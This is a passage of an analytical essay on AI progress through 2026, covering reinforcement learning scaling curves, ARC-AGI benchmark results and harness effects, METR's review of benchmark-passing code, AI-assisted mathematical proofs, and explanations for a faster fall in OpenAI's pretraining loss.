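R is the success rate after training with compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain from R_0 to R_max, and b sets how steep the curve is. With b = 2, close to the value for the final recipe, a model reaches 10% of that gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times C_mid.

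These constants correspond to the three ways a method can be weak. A low R_max, like a high irreducible loss, sets a limit that more training cannot overcome. A high C_mid means the method needs a fixed multiple of its rival's compute. A low b means this multiple grows beyond the midpoint. When Khatri and colleagues put an older loss function back into their recipe, b fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stays the same, the older version needs 1.4 times as much compute to match the newer one's performance at ten times C_mid.

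Well beyond C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−b), the same form as the reducible loss in pretraining. But b is about 2 here, compared with about 0.05 for language pretraining, so halving the remaining distance takes 1.4 times the compute rather than a million times. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore improves a model quickly and then levels off near the ceiling.

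Some changes to the recipe mainly moved the ceiling, and others mainly affected the speed:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
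| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time between generating attempts and training on them | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging the loss or rescaling the scores | Mostly speed |

More precise arithmetic improved training, which shows that a small flaw can limit a large run. The chips that generated the attempts used different software from the chips that trained on them, so the two groups calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. These small errors distorted the ratio of the probabilities, which the training rule uses, and more compute would not have corrected them.

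However, these ceilings depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Even the precise arithmetic now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Several of the changes probably made training more stable, so a recipe with most of them could work without any single one.

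Such a ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of problems. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so a laboratory can exceed the ceiling by spending more on pretraining.

Small tests could lead researchers to choose the wrong method, because small batches and short attempts looked better at first. Curves fitted to the first half of a run helped, because they closely predicted the second half, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. This is useful to a laboratory with many ideas and few chips, though comparing recipes in these experiments took runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. The predictions may be less reliable elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the accuracy of such predictions varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

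### Sutskever's case for a return to research

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the recent history of AI fell into three periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas. From about 2020 to 2025, they scaled up pretraining, because they had a recipe whose results reliably improved with size. He argued that text was now running out and computers were already huge, so the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

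Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he agreed that the resulting models would be different. Ord estimates that pretraining compute grew by about that much at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. So Sutskever doubted that one more step of that size would matter as much as supporters of scaling hoped.

Sutskever observed that models did very well on hard tests but could fail at simple work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and when told about that, bring back the first. He suspected that companies designed their reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind, and that models generalised too poorly to apply what they learned to ordinary work.

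Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models were like the first student, only more so. Patel wondered whether pretraining already provides the 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever replied that its main strengths were that there was so much data and that nobody had to choose it.

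The analogy predicts that training on one subject will help little with others. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The trained models were often more accurate on a single attempt, especially in mathematics, but solved fewer problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. For example, a model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time will almost certainly solve both at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

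Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this in the solutions. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, though the original might have used it with more attempts. On BoxNet, a task outside mathematics, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. These models somewhat resemble Sutskever's first student, but some of what they learned carried over.

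Sutskever cited the Transformer, which used 64 processors, and AlexNet, which he had helped design using two, as major ideas that had not needed the largest computers available at the time. R1-Zero fits this pattern if we count only its reinforcement learning. But that training worked because DeepSeek had already pretrained a very large model, using more than 25 times as much compute. Only someone who already had a model produced by scaling could demonstrate reasoning training with so little additional compute.

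### Whether reinforcement learning is just more scaling

Others see reinforcement learning as a continuation of scaling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei as saying that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit", and that reinforcement learning had become the new focus in 2024. Khatri and colleagues report that the compute used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Sutskever had heard that companies were now using more compute for it than for pretraining, but he would not call that scaling because he thought the real question was whether a company could find a more productive use for the compute.

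Progress did not slow after the apparent stall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

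The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that laboratories had not concentrated on, but the measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, a point Marcus had also made about companies' demonstrations. The acceleration may be weaker in work that is harder to score.

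The best models with reasoning training gained 14 points a year on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. If models had continued from GPT-4.5 at the older rate of 6 points a year, they would have reached only about 145 by then. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of reasoning training, because laboratories moved money and people away from models without it. Even so, anyone who forecast progress in 2024 from pretraining alone would have been much too pessimistic, because of a change of method that itself needed a great deal of compute.

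### How long reinforcement learning can keep scaling

Ord accepted that reinforcement learning had brought large gains, but expected further gains to require very large increases in compute. At the slope in OpenAI's chart, going from 20% to 80% on the AIME takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, or 100 times the inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits this: accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

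He then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times the training compute, the usual step between GPT models, improved performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching that step would take about a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

The early increases in reinforcement learning compute were affordable because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculated that a further million-fold increase would take five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.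 In October 2025, he thought the next tenfold increase would probably be the last cheap one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for these slopes is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and there were only a few data points. Laboratories also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of their costs. The paper adds that longer answers soon become cheaper, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. At such rates, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in about two years or less. This helps people who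 want today's abilities for less money, but those who want the best available model still have to pay for long answers.

After Ord's essay, the highest ECI score rose slightly faster than before, from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in June 2026, although his estimate might have suggested a slowdown. This does not refute the estimate, because the laboratories also improved their pretraining and reinforcement learning methods in 2026.

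The estimate depends heavily on those methods. According to the reply, the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO in their comparison, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, half as many tenfold increases in compute would be needed. The 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, and the million-fold increase would become a thousandfold. Both would still be expensive, but in the second case the better method would cut the compute needed by a factor of a thousand.

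## Tests on tasks the models had not seen, 2019–2026

Reasoning training raised scores most on tests that resemble its practice problems, so those scores alone can't show how well a model handles new problems. Sutskever, who thinks models generalise far worse than people, suspects that companies design the practice problems with public tests in mind. François Chollet, then at Google, had raised a broader version of this worry in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and proposed a set of puzzles that he hoped nobody could practise for.

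### Skill that data can buy

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system starts with priors, which its designers or evolution built in, and then gains experience, which for a neural network is mostly training data. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same amount of priors and experience, over a range of tasks that differ from what it has met before. To compare two systems fairly, a tester would choose a level of skill that both can reach, make sure they have similar priors, and see which needs less experience to reach it.

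By this definition, a high score on a task that developers know in advance is weak evidence of intelligence, because they can reach it with built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or with data. As an example of the second, Chollet described a program that stores situations from a video game with the best move in each, and in a new situation copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it will play any such game well, yet it generalises no better than it did at the start. We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in people only because nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have been able to learn it.

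Chollet's main definition of intelligence does not include compute, though he said testers could also compare compute, time or energy. A system that learns a rule from three examples therefore counts as intelligent by this standard, even if it needs an enormous calculation to do so.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees about three pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern, extending a line that bounces off obstacles, or finding the shape that appears most often. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. A grid of median size has 90 cells, each of which can be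 one of ten colours, so there are 10^90 possible answers, too many for random guessing to work.

The puzzles require only ideas close to those people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. They need no language or school knowledge. Chollet kept 200 of them private. People find the puzzles fairly easy but not trivial. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which crowd workers solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average. Ten workers were assigned to each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 99% of the puzzles.

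### Four years of low scores, then o3

Larger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. By Ord's figures, training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Far simpler programs did better. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters on a new puzzle's examples before answering.

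On this test, scaling up pretraining did worse than a modest amount of search. The foundation says that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly if they had to answer without reasoning. A person solving one of these puzzles often has to try several rules against the examples, which a model that answers at once cannot do.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better. ARC Prize tested a preview version on 100 semi-private puzzles, which it uses for testing commercial models, at two levels of compute:

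| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The rise in the share solved from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% was much larger and required a new method.

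ARC Prize concluded that more compute on GPT-4 could not have produced these results, and that "further progress is about new ideas". That is fair about pretraining, but the new idea was itself a way to use compute. Even the lower-compute setting used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. A model without reasoning training would have gained little from those tokens, and the training would have achieved much less without them.

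OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet had published them for developers to use, so this was within the rules. Most people, however, solve the puzzles without practice. When ARC Prize announced the result, it had not tested a version without this training, so an unknown part of the improvement came from preparing for the test.

### Practising for ARC-AGI-2

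ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. These puzzles take a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1, because the rules have several steps or depend on context. The foundation had expected o3 to score below 30% on the new set, even with high compute. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a score of 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, using a 4-billion-parameter model, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training.

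Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year's competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%. The winning programs run offline, so they could not call on a large commercial model. However, entrants could spend as much as they liked on training beforehand, and they had another year of better open models to build on. The increase from 24% to 91% therefore shows that programs can now do much more with limited computing at test time, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from better ideas about reasoning and how much from more practice puzzles.

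Practice on similar puzzles is a concern because ARC puzzles turned out to be easy to mass-produce. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. Eventually the practice set would cover the space of puzzles so densely that the private ones would differ little from those the model had trained on. Chollet had warned in 2019 against tests built on tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will.

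The foundation believes that this has happened, perhaps by accident, and gives one piece of evidence. ARC stores colours as numbers, and the testing prompt mentions neither ARC nor the colours. Yet while working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched green to 3 and magenta to 6, as ARC does. This shows that the model had seen ARC data and recognised the format, but not how many points it gained as a result. *PotARCin (2026)* raises another doubt about high scores on ARC-AGI-1, because a model that gives the right answer may not have learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

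### Networks with a few million parameters

Some very small networks have also done well. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), which won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards that year, describes a network with about 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network starts with a poor answer and a set of working values, then repeatedly passes both through the same two layers, correcting the answer a little each time. Reusing the layers gives it the depth of a much larger network without the extra parameters.

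The recursion may matter less than it seems. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It matched the recursive networks on ARC-AGI-1 and got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like them, it was trained on the examples that come with the test puzzles, with the answers hidden, and this may be the more important idea.

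Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that describe a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the Nvidia team's network, the two systems together scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either alone. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A model about fifty times larger had scored 24% a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles.

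These results are good evidence that a better method can replace a lot of scale. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But each of these small programs does only one thing. o3 could also write code and answer chemistry questions, and much of its cost came from being a general model. Nobody has shown that the small networks would keep their advantage if they had to learn everything else o3 can do.

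### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and plays with a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The foundation made the private games different from the 25 public ones so that practising on those would help less.

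The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than typical person among those who completed it. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, at which point the foundation stops the run. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy opening level counts for a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed only the opening level of each such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%.

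Scores then rose very quickly, partly because of a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

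Chollet accepted such settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because they are available to everyone and OpenAI did not develop them for this test. ARC Prize now reports scores both ways:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
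| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September tests also show that more reasoning effort made up for only part of the drop in Astra's score when the harness did not keep its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the harness that keeps the reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

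Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same numbers, which ARC Prize partly revised after publishing them. The title is only half right, because the model had also improved a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones. OpenAI has not explained the improvement, which may have come from more compute, a better method or a lot of practice on similar games. ARC Prize had foreseen that developers could train on artificial games resembling its own, and its deliberately unusual private games make this less effective but do not rule it out.

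Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. By Chollet's standard this is a remarkable result, since actions measure how much experience a player needs in a new game. But the count leaves out everything the model learned in training and any computation it does between moves. A model may compute without limit between moves, and so use compute in place of experience.

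That compute is still expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Higher effort settings did not always cost more. With the standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at its maximum setting and $38,166 at its low setting, presumably because better understanding of a game leads to fewer wasted moves.

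Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and was pleased that the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes about each game's objects and rules, an ability he had long said AI needed. He still expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games are a narrow test, since their rules are fixed, nothing happens by chance, and each has a definite end.

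### Code that passes its tests

In software, a model's test results can differ from how useful its work is in practice. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source programs, and a fix counts as correct if the program then passes a set of automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of such programs would reject about half of the fixes that pass.

METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and used the results to adjust its estimate, which remained about half. A change can pass the tests and still break something they do not cover, solve the wrong part of the problem, or make the program harder to maintain.

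The study had a small sample of four people and three projects, and its AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, which human contributors usually get. So the study does not prove that models cannot write acceptable code, but it does show that anyone who read the benchmark score as the share of finished work would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two.

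### Proofs that nobody had written

Memorisation cannot explain a proof of a theorem nobody had proved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

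These results show that language models do more than retrieve and lightly adapt what they have read. *ARC-AGI-3*, written only months earlier, described "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well beyond what machines could do. That claim is now hard to defend for mathematics, unless the new proofs turn out mostly to combine techniques that specialists already knew. Even then, the specialists had not found those combinations themselves.

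The proofs are weaker evidence of how efficiently models learn. A model that has read most of the mathematical literature has far more experience than any mathematician, so on Chollet's definition, proving a great theorem is evidence of very high skill and some ability to go beyond the training data, but not of human-like efficiency. Alpöge's proof was also partly human work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

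Mathematics also suits these models unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Both proofs have been written in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read, but the people who maintain Lean certified it the next day.

In mathematics, more compute can make up for much of a model's unreliability if a program can check its proofs and the model succeeds at least occasionally. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some lemma once in a thousand attempts. With 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, which the checker identifies automatically. Without the checker, someone would have to read thousands of convincing but mostly wrong arguments. The same program can score attempts during reinforcement learning, so a laboratory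 can use compute to train the model without paying an expert to mark each attempt.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team similarly thinks the year showed that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The team's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and is meant to measure whether models can both apply known ideas and invent new ones.

Elliptic curves are equations, and mathematicians use a number called the rank to measure the structure of their rational solutions, meaning solutions in fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The searches did not settle whether ranks can grow without limit,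 which is the question mathematicians most want answered. Finding more record curves cannot prove that ranks are unlimited, and proving that a limit exists would take an argument about all elliptic curves.

This limit is easy to exaggerate, because mathematicians have not answered the question either, and a few weeks before the Riemann proof, someone could have made the same point with that problem. Still, the example shows that a search needs a method that can reach the answer as well as a checker, and here a person supplied the method twenty years ago.

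### Work that no program can mark

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. Their point is about where AI improves fastest, since they still call it transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

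The training method gives good reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning needs scores, and a program can produce millions of them for mathematics but not for a business plan. The METR study is consistent with this, since the models did well on work that automatic tests could check and much less well on work that needed a maintainer's judgement.

The size of the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is hard to establish, though, because open-ended work is hard to grade, which is also why the gap exists. Researchers can measure progress on checkable tasks cheaply and precisely, but for open-ended tasks they need experts, who often disagree. Some of the apparent gap may come from better measurement of checkable tasks. Skills may also carry over between the two kinds of task, as when a model that has learned to plan and check its work in mathematics does the same on other tasks.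 The experiments with reasoning models found some transfer of this kind, but it was uneven.

Laboratories can narrow the gap by building more tools that check models' answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers. Because both conditions are expensive to arrange, it expects automation to spread first to fields where the investment pays. A company can write thousands of tests for accounting software because someone can specify the correct output exactly. Feedback on a task such as choosing a scientific question to study may take years to arrive, and people may still disagree about what it means.

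## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 and AI's part in it

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics, where a program can check the work, and fields where no program can. Choosing what to study takes judgement, but a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss on held-out text. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster than before. Some observers credit larger training runs, and others credit better methods. AI systems may also have begun to find better ways to train their successors, in which case compute was producing some of the ideas.

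### OpenAI's measurements

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Base models are pretrained but have not had reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same held-out code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

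overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. The last column below converts each loss (log-perplexity) back into a probability, averaged geometrically over the tokens:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
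| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a long passage. The model at 0.76 typically gives a correct ten-token passage about 4.5 times the probability that GPT-4 does, and a correct hundred-token passage about 3 million times.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complained that supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis never say which abilities will appear when. OpenAI partly answered this complaint by naming a range of loss in advance, but "further transformative" abilities are too vague to test. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's chart.

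In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

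The fall along the first line was uneven. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 over three or four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounted for 0.08. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The fall resumed with GPT-5.3, so the seven-fold figure mostly compares a steep decline with a plateau.

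### Why a slowdown would be normal

A scaling law predicts that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss will fall by less each year. The reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, but that percentage applies to a smaller amount each time.

A hypothetical model with a loss of 0.90, of which 0.50 is irreducible, has a reducible loss of 0.400. If its scaling exponent is 0.15 and compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls to 0.314, 0.247 and 0.194 over the next three years, which means yearly falls of 0.086, 0.067 and 0.053. OpenAI has not published the irreducible loss or the exponent for its code, so these numbers are only an illustration. They suggest that the old rate of 0.022 a year may need explaining as much as the new one.

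The same law shows how large a change would be needed to produce the break. The yearly fall in loss is roughly

a · (L − E) · ln(g)

where a is the scaling exponent, L − E is the reducible loss, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute. If a and L − E stay the same, a fall that is 7.1 times as fast requires ln(g) to be 7.1 times as large:

| Yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Yearly growth needed afterwards |
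|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 2-fold | 137-fold |
| 5-fold | about 90,000-fold |

The first of these is quite ordinary, since compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved as well. The second seems unlikely, and no laboratory could have achieved the third. Unless the measurements are wrong, the most natural reading is that the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing very slowly.

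### What could have caused the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is what happened. OpenAI is widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a bigger run after Spud. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to have proved this but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR for leaving it out.

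GPT-4.5 is some evidence for this. It was much larger than OpenAI's other models of the time, and Mowshowitz treats it as the exception to the plateau in pretraining. OpenAI could evidently lower the loss with a larger model in early 2025, but it then returned to cheaper ones.

gw's account combines larger runs with better methods, and these have different consequences. If larger runs did most of the work, OpenAI could have had the same improvement earlier by spending more. If the methods did, it could not, or only at a much higher price.

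The improvement in methods may also have come partly from AI. Programs that write code and run experiments could have helped OpenAI's researchers try more ideas. These programs had become much better by 2026, which would explain why loss began to fall faster that year, but so would several other events that year. Pachocki expects more such help from AI, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

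The break could also come from the measurements. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says its held-out dataset is small. Because all the models were tested on the same data, an unusually easy file would lower the loss for all of them, so a small dataset is more likely to distort the size of individual steps than to create a long decline. The dataset may still represent code in general poorly.

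OpenAI may also not have corrected its chart for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 per token instead of 0.91. That difference equals more than a year of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change would therefore make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

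The choice of training data could matter more. Raschka (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026) expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, so a model trained on more code would probably do better on it even if its predictions of other text had not improved. Such a gain would be useful to programmers but would not show a general advance.

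These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Larger runs after a pause | Old and new models lie on the same curve of loss against training compute |
| Two years of human research | New models need much less compute for the same loss, but the gain is mostly a single step |
| AI-assisted research | The compute needed for a given loss keeps falling at the new, faster rate |
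| More code in the training data | Loss on prose and other text falls much less |
| Change of tokenizer | The pattern changes if one measures loss per character |

The choice between them greatly affects forecasts. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, it takes about five or six months to go from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with roughly three years at the old rate. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall should slow once it has used its spare chips and accumulated research.

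### Loss against date and loss against compute

OpenAI's chart shows loss against date, which cannot separate compute from ideas. Both change with time, and the formula contains only their combined effect:

L(t) = E + A(t)·C(t)^(−a)

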